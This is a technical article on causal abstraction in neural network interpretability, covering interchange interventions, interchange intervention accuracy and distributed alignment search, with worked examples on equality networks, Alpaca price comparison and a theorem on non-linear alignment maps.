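A constructive abstraction works like this throughout. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, no low-level variable belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none. For each group, a function turns the values of its members into a value of the high-level variable. If $\Pi_X$ is the group for the high-level variable $X$ and $\pi_X$ is its function, then the translation of a complete low-level state $\mathbf{v}$ is

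$$\tau_\pi(\mathbf{v}) = \big(\pi_X(\mathbf{v}_{\Pi_X})\big)_{X \in \mathbf{V}_H},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{\Pi_X}$ is the part of $\mathbf{v}$ that belongs to the group and $\mathbf{V}_H$ is the set of high-level variables. The same functions translate interventions on whole groups, which gives $\omega_\pi$. The model $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if it is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ under $\tau_\pi$ and $\omega_\pi$. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, anyone who has specified the group functions has specified the whole translation.

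Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. They also conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction, in which all high-level interventions have low-level counterparts, is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) breaks any such grouping into three operations. We drop the variables that belong to no group, merge each group into a single variable, and then merge any of its values we no longer want to distinguish. Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, we can merge crimson and scarlet. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it merges combinations of LDL and HDL that have different effects.

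### The equality network in numbers

In the hand-built equality network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the group for $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ form the group for $B_2$. Each pair translates to 1 if its two values are equal and to 0 if they are not. Each input $x_k$ corresponds to $A_k$, and the output $y$ corresponds to $C$, which is 1 if $y$ is 0 and 0 if $y$ is positive. The neurons in the second hidden layer belong to no group.

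We can test this pairing with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a source input and record the values of one group, then run it on a base input with the recorded values in place of the group's own. For base $b$, source $s$ and group $\Pi$, the intervention is

$$\Pi \leftarrow \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_s)_\Pi \quad \text{while the network runs on } b.$$

Geiger and colleagues also define a version with several sources, each supplying the values for a different group. Here, the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, and the source is (0, 0, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches. The last column shows the base run with $h_3$ and $h_4$ taken from the source. As before, $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs.

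| | Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | Source (0, 0, 0, 1) | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1, h_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $h_3, h_4$ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $p, q$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network output $y$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $C$, translated from $y$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $B_1, B_2$ in the graph | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $C$ in the graph | 0 | 0 | 1 |

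The network and the graph agree in every column. The agreement after the swap is the most informative, because neither the base nor the source leads to the answer "same relation" on its own. The network gives that answer only when it combines a mismatch from the base with a mismatch from the source, as the graph predicts.

The swap also confirms that the last weights need the minus sign missing from the printed version. With +0.99, the output unit would receive 1.98 instead of −1.98, and the network would wrongly classify the relations as different. *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus sign in its output formula for a larger version of the network with eight input units.

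One successful swap is weak evidence, but here we can check every swap. When the objects are zeros and ones, the hidden units for a pair can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The output depends only on $p$ and $q$, which are each 0 or 1. It is 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they differ, whichever inputs the values came from. So the graph is a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs. The larger network, which compares three shapes, has 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the abstraction.

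The proof depends on using only hidden values that some input produces. Suppose that we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1) and set both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1. Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, we would translate them as a match, and the graph would give $C = 1$. But $p$ is now 2 and $q$ is 0, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates as $C = 0$. No input can produce this state, because at least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always 0. *Causal Abstraction* therefore leaves the group functions undefined for values that no input produces. The abstraction applies only when we recombine states that the network can reach, not when we set the units to arbitrary values.

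### Why matching outputs is not enough

Another small network from *Causal Abstraction* shows how a graph can get every output right and still be wrong about the mechanism. The network finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units,

$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

and its output is half their sum. On the input (3, 5), the units are 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5.

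A natural high-level model first compares the two numbers and then copies the larger one to the output. It has one intermediate variable, $Y^*$, which is 1 if $x_1 \geq x_2$ and 0 otherwise. We can work out $Y^*$ from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, since $Y_2$ is positive only when $x_2$ is larger. Geiger and colleagues present this model as the result of dropping $Y_3$, merging $Y_1$ with $Y_2$ and then merging their values.

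But the high-level model fails their definition. With (3, 5) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, the source gives $Y_1 = 2$ and $Y_2 = 0$. When we put these values into the base run, the network's output stays at (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5. In the high-level model, the swap changes $Y^*$ from 0 to 1, so the output becomes $x_1$, which is 3. The two disagree because the network adds $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, which gives only the size of the difference between the inputs. The hidden units also encode which number is larger, but the rest of the network doesn't use that information. If we drew the numbers at random from a continuous range, the high-level model would be right on every ordinary input and wrong on almost every swap. A correct model would have the size of the difference, $D$, as its intermediate variable and compute the output as $(D + x_1 + x_2)/2$.

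If we intervened only by choosing inputs, this difference would vanish, and every graph with the right outputs would pass, including a bare rule, whose graph has a single arrow from input to output. Geiger and colleagues put LIME in the same class. LIME is a popular method that explains a network's answer on one input by fitting a simple model to its outputs on similar inputs. It gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, whatever happens inside them. Its developers count this as an advantage because the method works on any kind of model, but it also means that LIME provides no evidence about intermediate steps.

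### Abstraction under translation

Requiring each high-level variable to have its own separate group of units is often too strict. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, which we redescribe by its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and its potential energy, $9.81mh$. The mass contributes to both energies, so it can't belong to just one group. Similarly, a single unit in a neural network often helps represent several concepts. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues report that a search for groups of units failed on a trained equality network, but rotating the activations of a hidden layer revealed the variables.

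A rotation is an example of a translation, which re-describes a model's state in new variables without losing any information. Mathematically, it is a bijection: each old state corresponds to exactly one new state, so we can always translate back. It also turns the old model into a new one. To compute with the new variables, we translate them back into the old ones, apply the old equations, and translate the result forward again:

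$$\mathcal{F}^*(\mathbf{v}^*) = \tau\big(\mathcal{F}(\tau^{-1}(\mathbf{v}^*))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ stands for all the old equations together and $\mathcal{F}^*$ for all the new ones. *Causal Abstraction* proves that the new model is always an exact transformation of the old one.

The same paper illustrates this with a tiny model that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden units store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

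$$y_1 = 0.940\,x_1 + 0.342\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2.$$

The output unit reverses the tilt and outputs 1 if the inputs add up to 2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), and we want to transfer only the first input's value. The network should then output 1, as it does for (1, 1). Copying $y_1$ from the source gives a sum of 1.77 and copying $y_2$ gives 0.23, so the output is 0 in both cases. We have to use a distributed interchange intervention instead, which means reversing the tilt for both runs, copying the first coordinate from the source to the base, and tilting the result back. This gives hidden values of 1.282 and 0.598, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

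It is also a different kind of intervention from those we have used so far. Fixing the first input's stored value at 1 doesn't fix either hidden unit. The units become $y_1 = 0.940 + 0.342x_2$ and $y_2 = -0.342 + 0.940x_2$, so both still depend on the second input. To allow for this, *Causal Abstraction* generalises the theory from fixing values to changing equations, which it calls mechanisms:

- A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. If $Y$ is normally true when $X > 5$, we might force $Y$ to be true.
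- A soft intervention replaces the equation with another equation. We might make $Y$ true when $X \leq 5$.
- An interventional computes the new equation from the old one. We might negate whatever equation $Y$ had before.

Any change to a model counts as an interventional, even one that doesn't isolate a sensible part of it. Geiger and colleagues therefore pick out sets of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two ways. Changes to different variables give the same result in either order, and a later change to the same variable completely replaces an earlier one. Overwriting single digits of a number meets both conditions if each digit counts as a variable, but negating an equation fails the second, because negating it twice restores the original. A set that meets both conditions is called an intervention algebra. Every translation by a bijection produces one, so we can treat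 the tilted inputs, or any other variables we reach by a bijection, as separate parts of the network.

We can now combine the two ideas by first re-describing the network and then grouping the new variables. A high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction under translation of $\mathcal{L}$ if it is a constructive abstraction of $\tau(\mathcal{L})$ for some translation $\tau$ in an allowed class $\mathcal{C}$. The class might contain only rotations, or all bijections.

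An example from the paper on computational explanation shows that the choice of class matters. In it, a circuit for the equality task has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$, so nothing depends on $D_1$. We rename $D_1$ as $B_1$ and define $B_2$ to be 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. The final answer is 1 exactly when the two pairs have the same relation, so $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The map from $(D_1, D_2)$ to $(B_1, B_2)$ is a bijection, and it turns the circuit into the familiar equality graph.

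To force $B_1$ to 1 in the original circuit, we would have to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also rewrite $D_2$ so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. Many people would deny that this intervenes on anything already in the circuit. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only rotations, it excludes this translation.

### Approximate abstraction

The definitions so far either hold exactly or fail, but useful high-level descriptions are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a model of the equatorial Pacific as its main example. The detailed version describes wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level version has one variable for the wind and one for the temperatures, and one state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Its predictions of what a change in the wind would do are useful but only approximate.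 The ideal gas law is also a useful approximation for real gases.

An approximate abstraction replaces the equation for exact transformation with a score. *Causal Abstraction* writes it as

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

We have to choose how to compare two states (Sim), how often each intervention occurs in the test ($P$), and how to combine the comparisons into one number ($\mathbb{S}$). For example, suppose the low-level model adds two whole numbers, while the high-level model rounds both down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 and 25, the low-level model gives 42, which translates to 40, but the high-level model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The models disagree by 10 whenever the last digits add up to at least ten, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average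 error is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues use the largest error instead, which here is 10.

The score that researchers most often quote for networks is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It counts a comparison as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and takes the average over interchange interventions:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\text{output of } \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{output of } \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big\}\Big].$$

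If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the causal model give the same output.

An average can make a systematic failure look negligible. For example, the hand-built equality network makes errors on pairs with very unequal differences. If we draw all four objects at random between 0 and 1, these errors affect only about 0.7% of inputs, and the graph's IIA for swaps of $B_2$ is about 99.3%. But if we draw the second pair so that its objects always differ by less than a thousandth, failures become common, even though only $P$ has changed. An IIA score is therefore uninformative without a description of the inputs used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses may need a perfect match over some range of inputs, but can accept less elsewhere.

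We can also make the abstraction exact by giving the high-level variables more values. Let the intermediate variables be the sizes of the two differences, $p$ and $q$, and let $C$ be 0 if the larger is more than 199 times the smaller and 1 otherwise. This model matches the network on all real-valued inputs and under every swap. It has as many variables as the equality graph, but it no longer describes a comparison of "same" with "different". The equality graph is easier to understand and describes what the network was meant to do, while the exact model also reproduces the network's mistakes. In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice for a network that a simple algorithm describes almost perfectly, but that strictly implements a more complicated algorithm with the exceptions built in. They think the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation,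 in part because simpler accounts may predict more.

### No computation without abstraction

These definitions bear on an old philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system to implement an algorithm. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states under which their steps correspond. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. The philosopher David Chalmers responded with a stricter condition, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the algorithm.

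Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise with causal abstraction. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of translations. The slogan "no computation without abstraction" expresses the claim that abstraction is necessary, but the account also makes it sufficient. A network does not implement the algorithm if it has no internal variables that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would, even if it gives all the right answers.

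This condition makes claims about algorithms refutable. A single swap was enough to show that the network that finds the larger of two numbers does not store "which is larger" in $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in the sense that the algorithm requires. Showing that a network doesn't implement an algorithm at all is harder, because the missing variable might be in another layer or appear only after another translation. We would have to rule out every translation in the class. That is feasible for a handful of units, but in a large network a failed search may just have missed the right layer or translation.

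The other half of the account, that abstraction is sufficient, is more controversial. It implies that the circuit with the idle $D_1$ implements the equality graph if we allow all bijections. Geiger and colleagues accept this, because the translation lets us control the circuit in terms of $B_1$ and $B_2$. They add that a true claim about implementation can still be a poor explanation, especially if we want to know what the system will do on new inputs. How informative the claim is depends on which translations we allow. If we allow every translation, then provably almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

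## How is a high-level causal model found inside a trained network?

To find out whether a network implements a causal model, researchers must first propose the model. They then guess which activations hold each of its variables and test the guess by swapping those activations between inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* set out this procedure in 2021. Later methods keep most of it but search for the right activations differently.

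### The test procedure

Suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each between 0 and 9. A person might add the first two and then the third, so a natural causal model has an intermediate variable $S = x + y$ and the output $S + z$. We pick a set of activations that might hold $S$, and choose (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. On the base, the causal model outputs 6. If we give $S$ its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

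We then carry out the matching interchange intervention on the network. An output of 12 counts as a success. The output would stay at 6 if the activations had no effect on the answer, and would be 15 if they carried all three numbers. The IIA is the share of successes over many pairs.

A good set of pairs includes some where the output should change and some where it shouldn't. With (2, 1, 6) as the source, $S$ is 3 in both runs, so the causal model predicts no change. Activations that also carry $z$ would fail this test, because the output would become 9, but activations that don't affect the output would pass it.

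A small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to read $x + y$ from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that sum to produce its output. The 2021 paper gives an example in which a network adds three numbers. One hidden unit always equals $x + y$ but has no effect on the output, which comes from another unit that adds all three numbers in one step. A probe would read the sum perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value would not change the output.

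### Searching one vector at a time

The paper's main experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, which the researchers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An algorithm had labelled the training data by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences and combining the results up a tree, so each step in the tree was a candidate variable. One was the relation between the objects of the two sentences without their quantifiers, such as "book" and "chair" in "every book" and "every chair".

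BERT has a vector of activations for each token at each layer. For each candidate variable, the researchers tried dozens of these vectors, swapping the whole vector each time. They used 1,000 examples, which gave a million ordered pairs. They reported the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members had the predicted effect and at least one swap changed the output, rather than reporting IIA. For the relation between the objects, the best vector gave a set of 383 examples. The same test on an LSTM gave a set of only 7, but the LSTM was also much worse at the task, getting 46% of test answers right compared with BERT's 88%. The researchers also tried slightly different causal models, in which the variable depended on one more word or on one or two fewer. All of these did worse, though the best of them came close, with 372 examples.

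Swapping a whole vector is crude because the vector may hold several variables. We could search smaller groups of neurons instead, but there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take about 19 years for one layer of a small equality network. Even that search would miss a variable that appears only after the vector is rotated. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives this as the reason for moving to distributed alignment search (DAS).

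### Distributed alignment search

In the last section's tilted model, we knew the angle in advance. DAS has to learn it. A similar network, with the same inputs and the same task, shows how. Its hidden values are

$$h_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2,$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. This is always correct. The high-level model stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, and checks that both are 1.

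To find $V_1$, we can try all sixteen combinations of a base and a source. Copying $h_1$ from the source gives the predicted answer in 15 cases, and copying $h_2$ gives it in 11. The only failure for $h_1$ occurs when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Changing $V_1$ to 1 should produce a yes, but the hidden values add up to 0.598 + 0.940 = 1.538, which is too low for a yes.

The two hidden values can be treated as a point on a plane. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 moves the point by (0.940, 0.342), along a line at 20 degrees to the $h_1$ axis. So we can copy the point's position along a tilted line instead of copying $h_1$, and leave its position at right angles to that line unchanged. In the case that failed, the hidden values then add up to 1.54 with the line at 0 degrees, 1.74 at 10 degrees and 1.88 at 20 degrees. The sum changes smoothly with the angle, so an algorithm can calculate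 which way to turn the line. All sixteen swaps succeed at 20 degrees and at every other angle from about 14 to 23 degrees, so a perfect IIA doesn't identify the exact direction here.

DAS does the same thing in many dimensions. Let $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ be the activations at the chosen place on the base and the source. An orthogonal matrix $R$ re-describes them along new axes at right angles to each other, without stretching anything. The first $k$ new axes form the subspace for the high-level variable. If $P$ keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the swap is

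$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,\mathbf{h}_b + P\,R\,\mathbf{h}_s\big).$$

As in the tilted model, we rotate, copy coordinates from the source, and rotate back. The base run then continues from $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$. If there are several high-level variables, each gets its own subspace and can have its own source.

The matrix $R$ starts out random. For each pair, the causal model gives the output $y^*(b, s)$ that should follow the swap, and the network gives a probability $p_R$ to each possible output. DAS minimises the cross-entropy loss

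$$-\sum_{b,s} \log p_R\big(y^*(b,s) \mid b, s\big),$$

which is large when the network gives the predicted output a low probability. Backpropagation carries the error back through the network to $R$, and gradient descent adjusts $R$. The network's weights and the causal model stay frozen. (The same loss could train the network's weights instead, but that would create the structure, not find it.) Researchers then measure IIA with the finished rotation, ideally on pairs that they didn't use to train it.

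Researchers using DAS still have to choose the layer, the tokens and the size of the subspace, so they usually run it many times and report the best result. They also have to decide what kinds of map to allow. Geiger and colleagues chose rotations partly for convenience, and note that a variable might lie along a curved surface, which no rotation would isolate. Non-linear maps could find it, but as the class of allowed maps grows, a perfect score is weaker evidence that the network implements the causal model.

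### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality. Their networks had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and were always right, even on new objects. The table shows the highest IIA for each causal model at each layer, where chance is about 0.5. The last column shows the best result in layer 1 when the researchers swapped groups of neurons without a rotation.

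| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first model is the equality graph with $B_1$ and $B_2$. It aligned perfectly with layer 1 of a 16-neuron network when each variable had eight dimensions, which used up the whole layer. With two dimensions each, the score was 0.97. The scores fall after layer 1, probably because the network has started to combine the two relations into an answer. The scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three training runs for the rotation and were measured on the pairs used to train it. But the model based on the first object's identity was scored the same way and stayed near chance.

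The second model also did well. It leaves out $B_2$ and does that comparison in the final step, so both models can be true of the same network. This is common with causal abstraction, because dropping a variable from a correct model often gives another correct model with less detail.

A high IIA doesn't show that the network has computed the variable, because it might only store the inputs and compute the variable from them later. If the subspace for "the first pair matches" held the identities of both objects, swapping it would also transfer whether they match. To check this, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace and tried to swap only the first object's identity, which gave an IIA of about 0.51. So the network seems to keep the relation and discard the objects, which would help explain why it works on objects it has never seen.

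The same check gave a different result for a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a perfect alignment in layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable. But a second rotation, within the subspace for the word relation, could separate the identities of the two words with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the words rather than the relation between them. Two networks can therefore both get a perfect score even though only one has computed an abstract relation by the layer tested. We expect them to differ on a new word, because BERT still has to compute how that word relates to the other one.

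### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained specifically for their task. The prompt contained a lower and an upper price, an instruction to say yes only if an item's cost lay between them, and then the cost. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

Each of Alpaca's activation vectors has 4,096 dimensions, so trying every possible size of subspace was impractical. The researchers developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It puts the rotated axes in a fixed order and gives each variable a stretch of neighbouring axes. The weight of axis $k$ in variable $j$'s stretch is

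$$M_{j,k} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are the ends of the stretch. The weight is close to 1 between the ends and close to 0 outside them. Gradient descent can move the ends because the weights change smoothly. During training, $\beta$ shrinks and the edges become sharper, and for the final test the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the space.

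They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Causal model | What the intermediate variables hold | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the cost is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the cost is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
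| Bracket identity | The two prices together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four models follow the rule "say yes if the cost lies between the two prices", but the two that check boundaries scored higher in the swaps, and their high scores were concentrated in a few places. The result of the check appeared around layer 10, a little after the cost in the prompt, and then at the last token before the answer. The other two models' scores were more spread out.

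Picking the best score from many layers, tokens and training runs gives a figure that is somewhat too high, so the tests on changed prompts are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the left-boundary model on prompts that always used the prices 5.49 and 8.49. With the rotation kept fixed, IIA was 0.94 on those prices and 0.95 on prompts that used 2.51 and 5.51. For the model with both boundaries, adding one of twenty irrelevant passages before the instruction lowered IIA from 0.86 to 0.83. It was also 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". There, the alignment weakened mainly in the top three layers at the last token, which makes sense if those layers turn the result of the check into a particular word.

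So Alpaca uses the same internal variable across superficial changes to the prompt. But in every test Alpaca compared a cost with two prices, so we don't know whether it would use the variable to compare dates or weights. The causal models always give the right answer, so they also can't predict which 15% of prompts Alpaca gets wrong. On a set of prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA for the two-boundary model was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer. A causal model that also explained the errors could in principle reach an IIA of 1.

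### Extensions since 2023

By 2025, there were enough ways of locating variables that researchers needed a common test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses IIA for most of its tasks and fixes the pairs of inputs in advance. In its multiple-choice task, the proposed causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To tell these two variables apart, the benchmark changes both the order of the answers and the letters. Suppose the right answer is option D, the fourth, in the base input, and option R, the second, in the source input. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the network answer B, the second letter in the base, while copying the letter should make it answer R.

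DAS was the best method overall. In the language model Gemma-2, DAS reached an IIA of 93% for the position and 97% for the letter at the best layer. It did much worse on two-digit addition, where the proposed variable was the carried 1. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping in the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best-layer IIA for DAS was 35% in Gemma-2, no better than chance, and 65% in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly. Their benchmark also leaves out every input that the network gets wrong, so a high score is evidence only about how the network reaches correct answers.

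*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of tokens. It uses a second network, trained to read a description of a variable, such as "the country of a city", and choose both the tokens and the subspace. Swapping the country from "Paris" into "Vienna is in" should make the model answer "France" without changing Vienna's other attributes. On a benchmark of such swaps, HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for an earlier version of DAS that used fixed tokens. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

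Some of this gain may not come from finding the variable more accurately. The best version of HyperDAS usually copied information from the last token of a city's name in the source into the second-last token in the base. If a token holds the country, we should be able to both read and change the country at that token. When Sun and colleagues made the method treat both inputs alike, the average fell to 76.9%, barely above the older method. They also had to hide part of the prompt from the second network, which could otherwise have learned to intervene only when the answer was supposed to change.

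Adding non-linear functions to DAS during training has also raised scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one such method raised the best IIA in Llama-3.1 from 64% to 79% for a city's country, but left it at 65% for the carried 1. The organisers want more controls to check that these methods find variables in the network rather than create them.

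Linguists have meanwhile used a simpler form of DAS that looks for a single direction. If $\mathbf{a}$ is a direction of length 1, the swap is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + (\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{h}_b)\,\mathbf{a}.$$

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses it to study sentences like "I know what the boy saw", where "what" (the filler) belongs with the empty place after "saw" (the gap). *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a causal model with one intermediate variable, for whether there is a filler. Transferring that variable's value from a sentence with a filler into one without should make the network predict a gap where it would otherwise predict a word like "him". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026)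 extends this work to other languages, including German and Dutch. The English and multilingual studies measure how much the intervention raises the odds of the predicted word, rather than how often that word becomes the network's top choice. This measure can detect a weak effect that IIA would miss, but a large effect on the odds doesn't guarantee that the top choice changes.

### Where the hypotheses come from

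These methods can only test causal models that someone has already proposed, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. If all the candidates are wrong, the best of them might still score fairly well. A single model might also fit only some inputs, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports for addition in GPT-2.

So far, most hypotheses have come from people's ideas about how to do the task. The equality graph came from cognitive science, the carried 1 from the way children learn to add, and the phrase relations in the first BERT experiment from the algorithm that labelled its data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reuses causal models that earlier studies had already tested. These are sensible places to start, but a network may do the task in a way no person would. The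 poor results for the carried 1 could be an example of this.

Another approach is to start with the network's behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first fits a simpler surrogate model to a language model's answers about quantities with units. The surrogate suggests that the numbers and the units provide separate cues. When 2 kilometres is compared with 900 metres, for example, the number cue favours 900 metres while the unit cue favours 2 kilometres. The researchers then use DAS to test whether the cues correspond to variables inside the network. A rule-based description of behaviour can therefore supply the causal model that the swaps test. It can also lead to hypotheses that include the network's mistakes, which a textbook method would leave out.

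*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction without anyone proposing it first. The main one is that the detailed system has a low-rank structure, which roughly means that many of its variables do similar jobs. The paper argues that this is a reasonable assumption for genes and biological neurons. A trained language model might not meet the condition.

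*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, argues that researchers have too much freedom, especially in choosing alignment maps. It proposes using linguistic theory to restrict the maps in advance. One of its examples is vowel harmony. In Turkish, the vowel in the plural ending depends on the last vowel of the noun, so "ev" (house) becomes "evler" but "at" (horse) becomes "atlar". Linguists explain this with a feature for whether the vowel is pronounced at the back of the mouth. If a network has a variable for that feature, switching it should change both the plural ending and other endings that follow the same pattern, so an alignment that worked only for plurals would fail the test.

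Such predictions would make the test harder to pass by luck, because the theory would have to predict results for words that researchers didn't use to find the variable. But the proposal assumes that networks have variables resembling the theory's, which is part of what the experiments are meant to test. A network could produce perfect Turkish plurals from different features, and a search restricted to the linguists' features would miss those. Linguists also disagree about many rules, and the approach offers little help with tasks like comparing prices. It would probably work best for choosing between alignments that score equally well, with other kinds of hypothesis still allowed.

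## Can any network be matched to any causal model?

A perfect IIA shows that swaps inside the network agree with the causal model under some alignment map. This result is more informative when such a map is harder to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that one almost always exists if we allow every possible map. Allowing only linear maps helps, but researchers have since found misleading matches with linear maps too. If a test covers too few kinds of input, even an exact match can lead us to credit the wrong part of a network.

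### A proof that almost any pairing works

The theorem is about interchange interventions, and it allows any bijection of a layer's activations as an alignment map. Given five assumptions, every causal model that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it:

- We can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
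- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that output.
- The network is large enough for the causal model to fit inside it, with causes in earlier places than their effects and at least one spare unit in every layer.
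- The network gives the right answer on every input.

A toy network shows the idea of the proof. It takes two digits, $x$ and $y$, stores them in two hidden units, and outputs their sum, rounded to the nearest whole number. The causal model adds in a stranger way. It has a variable $V$, which is 1 if $x$ is odd and 0 if $x$ is even, and its output is

$$V + 2\lfloor x/2 \rfloor + y,$$

where $2\lfloor x/2 \rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down to an even number. Both give the right sum every time, but nothing in the network separates odd numbers from even ones. With (3, 4) as the base and (8, 1) as the source, swapping $V$ should change the output from 7 to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. No rotation of the two hidden units makes such swaps work for every pair of inputs.

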